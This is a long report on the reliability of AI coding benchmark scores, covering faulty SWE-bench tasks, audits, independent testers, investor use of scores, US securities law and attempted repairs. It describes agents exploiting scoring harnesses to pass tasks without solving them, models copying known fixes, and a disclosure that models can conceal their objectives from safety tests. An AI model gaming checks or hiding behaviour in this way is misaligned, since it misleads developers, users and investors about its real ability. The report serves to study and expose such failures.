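If the other 362 problems were sound, the 82 faulty ones made up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Brand and Denain's estimate of 5 to 10%. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score 83.6%. R&D World listed Mythos 5 at 95.5%, which means it failed about 22 problems. Even if all 22 were faulty, it still passed about 60 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written, and contamination probably helped.

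### What changed after April 2026

The Berkeley results can't have caused OpenAI's February decision, which came before them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. But it withdrew that advice on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had jumped from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by programmers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. This audit looked for tests that were too lax as well as too strict. Many were again too strict, but the human reviewers named overly lax tests as the main fault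 in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

OpenAI's audit does not mention the Berkeley team or attacks on scoring software. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to abandon the benchmark. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 80.3% on it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The audit's detailed review of each task is still good evidence that many were faulty, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't easily check its work.

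Anthropic still quoted SWE-bench Pro in that June launch, two months after the Berkeley team's first report. By September, neither version of SWE-bench appeared in the tables for GPT-6 Astra or Muse Spark 1.3. Of the ten benchmarks in the Berkeley paper, only OSWorld and Terminal-Bench were still in those tables, both in newer versions. GAIA, which the team had attacked in April, was not in either model's table.

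Newer versions are not necessarily safer. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* lists a May revision of Terminal-Bench that repaired 28 of its 89 tasks and a July version with a new set of 74 tasks. Version 4.0, which has 66 tasks, made further task repairs and set new limits on time and memory. Repairing individual tasks does not fix a flaw in the shared harness, so someone would have to repeat the Berkeley attack on version 4.0 to learn whether it still works.

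Google's disclosures changed little. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* already stated that Gemini's scores came from one attempt per task unless otherwise noted, and that most rivals' scores came from the rivals themselves. In May, its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* named the leaderboards used and, for Terminal-Bench, the scaffold. Marie describes much the same approach in September. OpenAI and Meta changed the benchmarks they advertised, but neither cited the Berkeley results as a reason in its September announcement.

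### An audit trail for each score

In an essay accepted for publication in *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Companies would publish each score with an account of how people had reviewed the benchmark, what they had removed and how much uncertainty remained. The account would also list any hidden requirements in the tests and describe the steps taken against leaked answers. If part of the benchmark was cleaner than the rest, the company would also publish a separate score for that part.

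SWE-bench scores would be much easier to interpret if companies reported one score on all 500 tasks and another that left out the faulty ones. If the score on the remaining tasks was high, readers would know that the result did not depend on guessing hidden requirements.

The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot inspect. Ganhotra's examples include OpenAI's "Expert-SWE", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had vetted them. It has continued to publish scores from internal tests, labelling eight rows of its GPT-6 tables that way. Companies have a good reason to keep some tests private, since secret tasks are harder to memorise, but they could describe how they reviewed the tasks without revealing them.

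Ganhotra's audit trail mainly describes the benchmark, so even a complete one might not show cheating in a particular run. For example, a review of the SWE-bench tasks would not have revealed IQuest-Coder-V1's copying.

### What independent testers can check

Independent testers remove some of the inconsistencies in companies' tables. Vals AI ran all models on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with the same scaffold and one attempt per task. Artificial Analysis shows the effort setting beside many of its results. Its *Terminal-Bench 4.0* ranking has Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the gap between first and third place is about two tasks.

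Testers can also check whether they can reproduce a company's score. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, reproduced OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 using OpenAI's own scaffold before testing other models, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not make up or misreport the results.

A reproduced score can still be wrong if the benchmark is faulty. Vals AI graded its runs with the tests that came with Terminal-Bench, and CAIS used the same SWE-bench Pro tasks that OpenAI later found to be about 30% broken. If a harness accepts results that an agent has faked, it will also accept them on an independent tester's computer. According to its *GPT-6 Astra* page, one of Artificial Analysis' indexes combines seven evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, so a flaw in Terminal-Bench's harness would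 affect that index too.

Sometimes testers cannot be sure which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* says several organisations reported that they could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this fallback rate was 100%. OpenAI had the same difficulty when it compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude models. For two benchmarks, it put scores from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, in the column for Fable.

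The AI researcher Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that people underestimate how hard independent evaluation is. The most useful testers also check the benchmarks they run. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page and uses only the 484 tasks it has confirmed run properly on its computers. Artificial Analysis stopped using SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's July audit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. It had found that some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of earlier changes.

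## Whether investors rely on benchmark scores

Investors see benchmark scores, but there is little evidence that the scores determine what they pay for large AI companies. Buntz says investors use scores to justify valuations but doesn't name any who do. Analysts trying to explain the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI start from sales, profit margins and computing costs. Scores could matter more for a company that has built a model but has few customers, though there is little evidence for that either.

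### A benchmark lead in an investment rating

One analyst who did use a benchmark score is Rolfes (2026) of PitchBook, a firm that sells data and research to investors. In *Anthropic*, Rolfes rated the AI company's business in June, shortly after a funding round valued the company at $965 billion.

The rating combines five scores out of 10. Revenue quality counts for 25%, capital efficiency, governance and "moat durability" for 20% each, and independence in computing for 15%. Moat durability is how well a company can keep its advantage over competitors. Rolfes gave Anthropic 9.0 for it and began the explanation with SWE-bench Pro, calling it "the benchmark most correlated with real-world coding performance". Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on that benchmark and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

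Rolfes then wrote that "the moat is not the benchmark", and expected a benchmark lead to halve within six to twelve months. Rolfes saw Anthropic's lasting advantage as its coding product, Claude Code, which had a 54% share of enterprise coding. Customers had built it into the systems they use to test and release software, so they could not easily replace it with another company's model. Claude Code brought in about $2.5 billion a year, only about 5% of Anthropic's $47 billion annualised revenue, although programmers also use Anthropic's models through other companies' tools.

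The benchmark could not have changed the overall result much. Anthropic's combined rating was 8.2. If Rolfes had cut the moat score from 9.0 to zero, the rating would have fallen to 6.4, still well above OpenAI's 4.8.

Critics of Anthropic's valuation use scores too. Cordle argued in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that benchmarks did not support the company's growth story, because the best model averaged only 48.45% on LongDS-Bench. Cordle's other arguments, about falling prices for AI use and the share of revenue that cloud companies take, bear more directly on the valuation, because an investor cannot infer from a score of 48% what customers will pay for the work a model can already do.

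### How much cheating would erase the lead

The Berkeley exploit passed all 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks without solving any, so an investor might ask how much cheating would produce the lead that Rolfes cited. That lead of 10.6 points is about 77 tasks, or some 15% of the roughly 506 that Opus 4.8 passed. If Opus 4.8 passed those 77 by cheating and could not have solved them honestly, and GPT-5.5 never cheated, the two models would have solved the same number of tasks. In the earlier formula, *h* for Opus 4.8 would then be 0.106 ÷ 0.414, or about 26%, meaning it would have cheated successfully on about a quarter of the tasks it could not solve.

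There is no evidence that this happened. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is about four times its standard error if each task counts as an independent trial. If both models had cheated at similar rates, Opus 4.8 would still be the better model.

In Cursor's tests, blocking access to known fixes lowered Opus 4.8's score by about 14 points. That drop was larger than the model's lead over GPT-5.5, but its score stayed above the 69.2% that Rolfes quoted. The two set-ups are not strictly comparable, but the results give no reason to think that copying produced the published lead.

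The evidence of faulty tasks is much stronger. A month after Rolfes's note, OpenAI published its estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An investor who had relied on the 10.6-point lead would have had to reassess it, even if neither model had cheated.

### Revenue and margins in PitchBook's estimates

Rolfes estimated Anthropic's fair value separately from the rating, without using benchmark scores. The main inputs are revenue in 2030 and gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. For an AI company, computing is the largest of those costs.

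| Scenario | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Fair value of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear case | Below 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base case | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Needed to justify the May price | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull case | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

A margin below 35% would put the company's value 70% to 81% below the May price. A better model could raise revenue in 2030, but an analyst would have to guess by how much. Rolfes also estimates that a lead from 2026 would have faded long before 2030.

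### Working back from the price

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, ran the calculation in the other direction, from the prices in the latest funding rounds to the revenue that would justify them. The method treats a company as worth the cash it will produce. Cash that arrives later counts for less, because investors have to wait for it and may never get it. In simplified form, the equation is

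P = Σ Rₜmₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ + R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g)/[(r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰],

where the sum runs over the first ten years. P is the price, Rₜ is the revenue in year t, and mₜ is the share of that revenue left as cash after costs, taxes and investment. The discount rate r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the company's growth rate after year ten.

Peterson's main case uses a discount rate of 15%, a cash margin that rises from −10% to 25%, and growth of 2% a year after year ten. To be worth $965 billion under these assumptions, Anthropic would need revenue of $1.469 trillion in year ten, up from $47 billion now, or growth of 41% a year. At a 25% margin, that revenue would produce about $367 billion in cash. A business producing that much cash and growing 2% a year would be worth about $2.88 trillion in year ten, or about $712 billion today. So roughly three quarters of the $965 billion depends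 on cash that Anthropic would earn after year ten.

At a price of $852 billion, OpenAI would need $1.321 trillion in revenue. If investors required only a 10% return and the companies eventually kept 40% of revenue as cash, the required revenue would fall to $386 billion for Anthropic and $347 billion for OpenAI. Doubling current sales lowers the revenue the companies would need in the main case by only 2 to 3%.

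A benchmark score has less bearing on these prices than current sales do. It measures a model that the company will probably replace within months, whereas most of the price depends on what the company earns after 2036. A high score could still persuade an investor that the company will stay ahead for a decade, but that judgment depends as much on the company's staff, money and computing capacity as on the model.

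Peterson assumes that investors value companies by their future cash and does not measure how they decide. Peterson acknowledges that the public record cannot establish what investors expected. The reasons investors gave publicly stressed adoption by businesses and the use of agents for complex work. Peterson also cites a Reuters report that investors were using multiples of future revenue, and that Anthropic forecast $190–200 billion of revenue for 2028. Public explanations are partly advertising, so investors may have looked at benchmark scores without mentioning them.

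Cloud companies that invest in AI developers also sell them computing, so they can profit from those sales as well as from a rise in the share price. Rolfes lists Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest shareholders and its largest sources of revenue. Such a company could gain from an investment even if it thought the share price was too high.

### What Anthropic told investors

Investors got much more information in October from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public, and is answerable under securities law for the filing's contents.

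*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year had risen from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about 48 cents for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic had projected 56 cents, a figure Rolfes cited in June, so the cost that mattered most in PitchBook's estimate was lower than expected.

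Future costs were the main worry. Tully counted about $630 billion of computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic could not cancel. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put the total commitments at $895.4 billion after the company amended its filing. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing.

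Growth had also slowed, as Nolan (2026) emphasised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue rose by about 147% from the first quarter to the second, then by about 47% to $17.0 billion in the third.

Investors concentrated on these figures when they argued about the price. In *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, Fried (2026) quotes Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures. Tunguz's case for a very high price was Anthropic's fast growth, high margin and operating profit. His case against was that the company had promised to pay for $637 billion of computing with no guarantee that its customers would stay. He doesn't mention benchmarks in the remarks Fried quotes.

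Anthropic warned investors about the limits of alignment testing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company disclosed its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Anthropic said this could make a model's alignment harder to measure. The warning is about whether models behave as their developers intend, which coding scores don't measure, but a model that can hide its behaviour from a safety test might also hide a shortcut in a benchmark run.

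Between May and October, the valuation investors expected for Anthropic roughly doubled, from $965 billion to between $1.8 trillion and $2.0 trillion. During those months, OpenAI declared a large part of SWE-bench Pro broken. If that benchmark had been an important reason for Anthropic's valuation, its loss of credibility should have hurt the company. The increase is only weak evidence that investors didn't rely heavily on the benchmark, because so much else changed over the summer. The new valuation was also above PitchBook's bull case, so Rolfes's estimates of revenue and margins had not predicted it either.

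### From model quality to sales

Revenue and model quality are hard to separate as explanations of a share price, because customers pay for what the models can do. Azhar (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue came from models no more than six months old. Some of this may come from existing customers moving to the newest version, so it does not prove that they would have left without one. But Fried notes that many customers pay by usage and commit for no more than a year or so, which makes them less securely tied to Anthropic than Rolfes suggested. Fried describes the shares as partly a bet that Anthropic's models will stay good enough to justify premium prices.

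A model can lead on a benchmark and still disappoint its users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, linked the slower growth in the third quarter to a rough patch in "relative practical model quality". Mowshowitz wrote that people disliked Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. In June, Rolfes had praised Opus 4.8's lead on SWE-bench Pro. Mowshowitz also mentioned a possible seasonal dip and customers' concerns about data retention, so model quality may explain only part of the slowdown.

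The same account gives a rare example of a price reaction. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value after the third-quarter revenue figure came out. Mowshowitz thinks the fall was small because traders already knew about the problems with the models. They could have learned about them from users' complaints, test results or both. Traders reacted to the sales figure, but they had apparently been following model quality before it appeared.

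Business customers seem to judge AI mainly by its results. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* describes a survey of 820 decision-makers in which the leading measures of success were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Those measure how AI performs once a company is using it, and companies may still use benchmarks to decide which models to try. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over its competitors largely to its early focus on business customers, a commercial rather than technical explanation.

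A misleading score could raise a valuation indirectly, by attracting customers whose spending impresses investors. The effect would probably not last if the model worked badly, since customers who pay by usage can stop at any time. It could last longer if the company used the first sales to raise money and build a better model.

### Companies with little or no revenue

Sales do not explain every AI company's price. In June, Rolfes compared five companies by dividing each one's valuation by its estimated annualised revenue:

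| Company | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Databricks | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | 24.8 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
| xAI | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78.1 |
| SSI | $32 billion | $0 | No finite value |

The figure is the value assigned to xAI in its merger with SpaceX, not a price that outside investors paid for xAI alone.

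Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had a valuation of $32 billion and no revenue, so its investors must have been paying for something they expected in the future. This does not show that they relied on benchmarks, because a start-up that has not released a model has no published scores. Its investors have to judge the founders, the research plan and the chance of an enormous success.

Scores could matter most at the stage in between, when a company has a model that outsiders can test but few sales. For example, IQuestLab's uncorrected score on SWE-bench Verified put its model ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. That could be a strong selling point to a fund choosing between young companies. There is no evidence that anyone invested in IQuestLab because of the uncorrected score, but a similar error would matter much less to an investor who could see $11.6 billion in quarterly sales.

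### Research on how funders respond

Researchers have begun to study the connection between benchmarks and funding, including in Chan's *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which funders respond to scores. It has six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and four types of funder: venture capital firms, corporations, governments and foundations. Each round represents a month. The companies divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, an evaluator publishes their scores, and customers and funders then react.

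The simulated funders consider benchmark scores, customer adoption, press coverage and safety incidents. Their money goes into the companies' budgets for the next round, so a high score can help fund work on the next one. A company's published score is its best measurement so far, which imitates how companies report results. A lucky measurement can therefore keep attracting money until the company improves enough to match it.

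The simulated benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do, so a company that follows the scores invests in a different mix of abilities than its customers want. Dave and colleagues used the simulation to test whether benchmark makers should keep their questions and scoring weights secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few.

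Funders in the simulation rely on scores because the researchers designed them to, so the results cannot show whether real funders do. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses for others to test. If real funders do behave like the simulated ones, an inflated score could do lasting damage, because money would go to the company that is best at raising scores.

Anthropic's share price now makes a more direct test possible. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, describes a plan for the company and some existing shareholders to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The shares now trade publicly, so researchers can compare the price just before and just after a benchmark result comes out. A correction to a published score would be a better test than a product launch, when the company announces the model,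 its price and its scores at the same time. If a listed company lowered a published score by five points, as IQuestLab did, and nothing else about its products changed, the movement in its share price would give some idea of how much investors had cared about the score, though part of any fall could come from lost trust in the company.

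## When a benchmark claim to investors could break the law

A benchmark score can mislead investors without breaking US securities law. An investor who sues must show that the company made a false statement or left out a fact needed to keep its statement from being misleading. The false statement or omission must also be material, meaning likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. Depending on where the score appeared, the investor may also have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

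### What an investor has to prove

The broadest provision is Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5, which prohibits false and misleading statements "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*). It could apply to a launch post or a slide shown to a venture fund if the statement was made in connection with a sale of shares.

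Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies only to registration statements, such as the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October. Under the US Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, anyone who acquired the shares can sue over an untrue or missing material fact. The two provisions differ most on silence and intent:

| | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any made in connection with a purchase or sale of securities | Those in a registration statement |
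| Half-truths | Covered | Covered |
| Silence | Not covered | Covered if the law required the company to disclose the fact |
| Intent to deceive | The investor must prove it | The investor need not prove it |

A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because it omits something readers need to understand it. The US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and it had not discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel. Its share price fell 41% in 2018 after it announced that customers had booked less storage space. The Court held unanimously that silence alone does not break Rule 10b-5(b), even if another rule required the company to speak. Investors must identify a company statement that the omission made misleading. The SEC can still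 enforce its own disclosure rules.

A company does not break Rule 10b-5(b) merely by leaving a bad benchmark score unpublished. But if it claims that its model led on every coding benchmark it ran, an unpublished bad score on one of them makes that claim false.

Materiality is an objective test that depends on a fact's "significance" to "a reasonable investor", as the Supreme Court put it in *TSC Industries v. Northway* in 1976. Investors in the largest AI companies argue mainly about revenue and computing costs, so they would find it hard to show that a few points on one benchmark were material. Investors in a start-up with a model but few sales would find it easier.

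Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraud, so intent matters. Lawyers call this element scienter, and Texas Lawbook, a legal news site, describes claims under Rule 10b-5(b) as "scienter-based". Lower courts generally accept serious recklessness, as well as a deliberate lie, as scienter.

### An accurate score from a benchmark that others later break

Suppose a company's model scores 80% on a benchmark without cheating, and the company reports the score. Three months later, researchers show that an exploit can pass every task without solving any.

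An investor's claim would fail because the statement was neither false nor misleading. The model did score 80%, and investors who assumed it did so without exploiting the benchmark were right. Under Section 11, courts judge a registration statement as of the date it took effect. The benchmark was already exploitable on that date, but the flaw had not affected this model's result. Under Rule 10b-5, the investor would also have no evidence of intent, since the company did not know about the flaw.

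The answer could change if the company didn't know its model had cheated. IQuestLab, for example, had to correct its model's score from 81.4% to 76.2% after outsiders found that the model had copied answers. If a company made the same mistake in a registration statement, not knowing would not be a defense, because Section 11 creates liability "even for innocent" misstatements, according to the US Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

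The wording would matter too. It would be false to say the model "solved" 81.4% of the tasks, but literally true to say it "scored" 81.4%, so investors would have to argue that the second claim was a half-truth. Either way, they would need to show that a five-point error was material. If the mistake appeared only in a launch post, Rule 10b-5 would apply instead, and under that rule an honest mistake would not be fraud.

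### A score published after the company saw its model cheat

Now suppose the company's engineers read the transcripts before the launch and saw the model copy answers, but the company published the score without mentioning the copying. The score would be a half-truth, because it accurately counts the tasks passed but most readers would take it as the share the model had solved.

The engineers' knowledge is strong evidence of intent, but the people who wrote the announcement might not have known what the engineers saw. The company might also argue that it considered the model's web searches legitimate, since testers disagree about what counts as cheating. If those defenses failed, the case would depend on materiality.

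The size of the error would then matter. Few investors would care about an error of less than one point, like Claude Opus 4.6's on BrowseComp. An error of about five points, like IQuest-Coder-V1's, might be material to investors in a start-up.

The company could avoid the problem by disclosing the cheating. The Supreme Court said in *Omnicare* that investors read a statement together with the text around it, including hedges and disclaimers. A footnote that gave the score with the copied answers excluded would probably correct the misleading impression. A general note about effort settings or scaffolds would not, because readers still wouldn't know about the copying.

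### A claim to have "the best coding model"

A company that claims to have the best coding model, without giving a figure, could be breaking the law only if that is a factual claim that someone can check. Courts treat vague praise as "puffery", or sales talk that a reasonable investor would not rely on.

In *Omnicare*, the Court imagined a chief executive who says the company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market. This is "not mere puffery", because anyone can compare resolutions. If a competitor had introduced a sharper television a month earlier, the statement would be untrue even if the executive didn't know.

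"Best coding model" has no equivalent measure. One model may repair more bugs while another is faster or cheaper, and even on a single benchmark, which of two models ranks higher can depend on the scoring rule. A court would therefore probably treat the phrase alone as sales talk. This is an inference from an example the Court used to explain the difference between fact and opinion, not from a ruling on puffery. The same phrase above a table of coding scores would be riskier, since readers could take it as a summary of the table. "The highest score on SWE-bench Pro" would be a checkable statement of fact.

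Adding "we believe" gives the company some protection. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had written in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal. The US government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

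An opinion can still mislead readers about its basis. In the television example, the executive could sincerely believe that the company's sets were the sharpest and still create liability by saying so without having checked competitors' specifications. An AI company would run a similar risk if it wrote in an S-1 that it believed its coding model was the best but had not compared it with any other model. The risk would also be high if the company's own tests consistently ranked a rival's model higher.

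Leaving out one unfavourable test would not be enough to make a company's opinion misleading. The Court gave the example of a company whose opinion was approved by six senior lawyers and doubted by one junior lawyer, and said the company could state the opinion without mentioning the doubts. But any reason the company gives for its opinion is a factual claim. If it says it believes its model is the best "because it solved 80% of the tasks", investors can challenge the 80% figure.

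### What regulators have punished

The closest precedents are cases about "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI does. In March 2024, the SEC announced penalties against two investment advisers, $225,000 for Delphia and $175,000 for Global Predictions, as reported in Fund Directions' *Avoiding SEC ‘AI washing’ penalties*.

Delphia started collecting data in 2019 but never used it with AI, despite claiming that it did, according to the trade publication PLANADVISER. SEC examiners identified the problem in 2021, but Delphia did not adequately correct its disclosures until 2023. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial adviser". It also could not substantiate its claim that it had outperformed the International Monetary Fund's forecasts by 34%. That claim resembles a benchmark comparison, but the SEC also relied on marketing rules for investment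 advisers, which would not normally cover an AI developer.

The SEC brought its first such case against a public company, Presto Automation, in January 2025. Presto sold a voice system that took drive-through orders at restaurants. The consulting firm StoneTurn says the SEC compared Presto's public claims with data on the system's actual performance and found discrepancies. Another company had developed the technology, and people had to step in far more often than Presto had told investors, according to the website State of AI. Presto settled without paying a penalty. In a dispute over a benchmark score, the SEC could similarly compare the published score with the transcripts.

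The best precedent for a misleading percentage is a consumer-protection case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed that the tool was more than 98% accurate on text from all types of generative AI program, according to the FTC's notice of the case (2025). In independent testing, it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, the National Law Review reports. Workado had trained the tool almost entirely on academic writing but marketed it to ordinary users, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

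The FTC alleged that Workado had violated Section 5(a) of the FTC Act. Its final order in August 2025 bars Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence". CyberScoop reports that Workado must also keep its test data for later review and write to its customers about the settlement. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing.

This law does not require a sale of shares, so the FTC could in principle act on a misleading score in a launch post that no investor had read. An AI company that ran a public benchmark and reported the result accurately would have better evidence than Workado did. It would face more legal risk if it presented the score as the share of customers' bugs that its agent would fix, since METR's reviewers rejected many repairs that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The evidence that would satisfy the FTC is still unsettled.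 The law firm Crowell & Moring expects that evidence to include information about how a company tested and trained its model, according to *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025).

### Lawsuits and statements in 2026

No 2026 court case or regulator's statement appears to address an AI company's benchmark scores, but investors are suing over other claims about AI. Randall (2026), in *AI lawsuits surge to dominate securities class action filings in 2026*, reports that securities class actions rose 30% in the first half of the year.

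A shareholder suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, comes closest to a dispute about a model's quality. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) describes the complaint, filed on October 2. In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro was "showing great improvements" and would arrive in June. In July, Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule. The shareholder alleges that Alphabet concealed "disappointing training results". The court has not ruled on the allegations.

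If the shareholder is right, Pichai's remark about improvements raises the same issue as a claim to have the best model. The remark is vague by itself, but it could mislead investors if the company's own results pointed the other way. Microsoft faces a related suit in which a shareholder says its leaders promoted the success of its AI products while the company fell behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*.

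Courts are willing to apply the half-truth test to statements about AI. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a federal judge in New York allowed part of a case against the health company CVS to continue based on "actionable half-truths" about the effects of its AI use. The ruling lets investors try to prove their claims but does not mean CVS broke the law.

The SEC is also watching AI companies' disclosures. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October that the agency would act if companies did not give investors accurate material information (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). His reported remarks do not mention benchmarks.

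The SEC's most relevant guidance dates from June 2024, when its staff said they would consider whether companies had a reasonable basis for claims about AI's prospects, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). In December 2025, an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and disclose how their boards oversee it. Neither is a binding SEC rule.

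### What the public warning changes

Since the Berkeley results came out in April 2026, investors have had public warning that popular benchmarks can be exploited. A company can now argue that a reasonable investor no longer treats a bare percentage as proof of ability, and that the company did not need to mention a well-known weakness.

This argument is much weaker if the company's own model cheated, because investors can read the Berkeley paper but usually not the company's transcripts. In *Omnicare*, the Court noted that a company has special knowledge of its business that an ordinary investor lacks.

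Section 11 also bars a claim if the defendant proves that the buyer knew of the untruth or omission when acquiring the shares. Reading the Berkeley paper would not normally give a buyer that knowledge, because the buyer would know that a model could cheat on SWE-bench Pro but not that a particular model had cheated in the run that produced its published score.

The warning also makes it harder for a company to claim it could not have known. This does not affect the company's liability under Section 11, which does not require knowledge. Under Rule 10b-5, failing to check the transcripts is not fraud in itself, but if engineers had pointed out the Berkeley findings and managers had decided not to look, investors could use that decision as evidence of recklessness. A specific warning counted against Delphia when the SEC cited the two years the company took to correct its disclosures after examiners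 had raised the problem.

The Berkeley results may make the most difference to statements of opinion in a registration statement. Before the results, a company that wrote "we believe our benchmark scores reflect real ability" could more easily argue that investors would not expect it to have checked for cheating. Investors who know that the benchmarks can be exploited have more reason to expect that check. If the company didn't do one, the statement could be misleading even if the company sincerely believed it.

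## What would make a published score dependable

A benchmark score is most dependable when the agent cannot reach the software that produces it. The Berkeley team tried to repair the ten benchmarks it had broken, and the repairs held best on those that already kept the agent well separated from the scoring. But separation can't correct a faulty test or hide an answer already on the internet. A dependable score therefore also needs sound tasks and a check of what the agent did.

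### One round of patches

Wang and colleagues used two AI coding agents for the repairs, with BenchJack as the attacker and the other as the defender. The defender studied each successful exploit and BenchJack's list of flaws, then changed the benchmark's software to block them. The team then reran the original exploit on the patched benchmark and had BenchJack look for a new one.

The patches stopped almost all the original exploits. Anyone who had tested them only in that way would have thought the benchmarks were fixed. But BenchJack found a new exploit for every benchmark:

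| Benchmark | Hack rate before patching | Tasks the new exploit passed | Hack rate after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 98.7% | 74 of 75 | 98.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 228 of 241 | 94.6% |
| SkillsBench | 89.8% | 79 of 88 | 89.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 400 of 500 | 80.0% |
| NetArena | 99.4% | 3,487 of 5,030 | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 171 of 731 | 23.4% |
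| AgentBench | 33.2% | 135 of 903 | 15.0% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 29 of 369 | 7.9% |
| WebArena | 100% | 52 of 812 | 6.4% |

The hack rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena.

On SWE-bench Verified, the defender blocked any submission that touched certain settings files, because the first exploit had depended on one. The new exploit was in an ordinary part of the project's code instead. It failed on 100 tasks, mostly from Django, where it could not always imitate the format of the test results.

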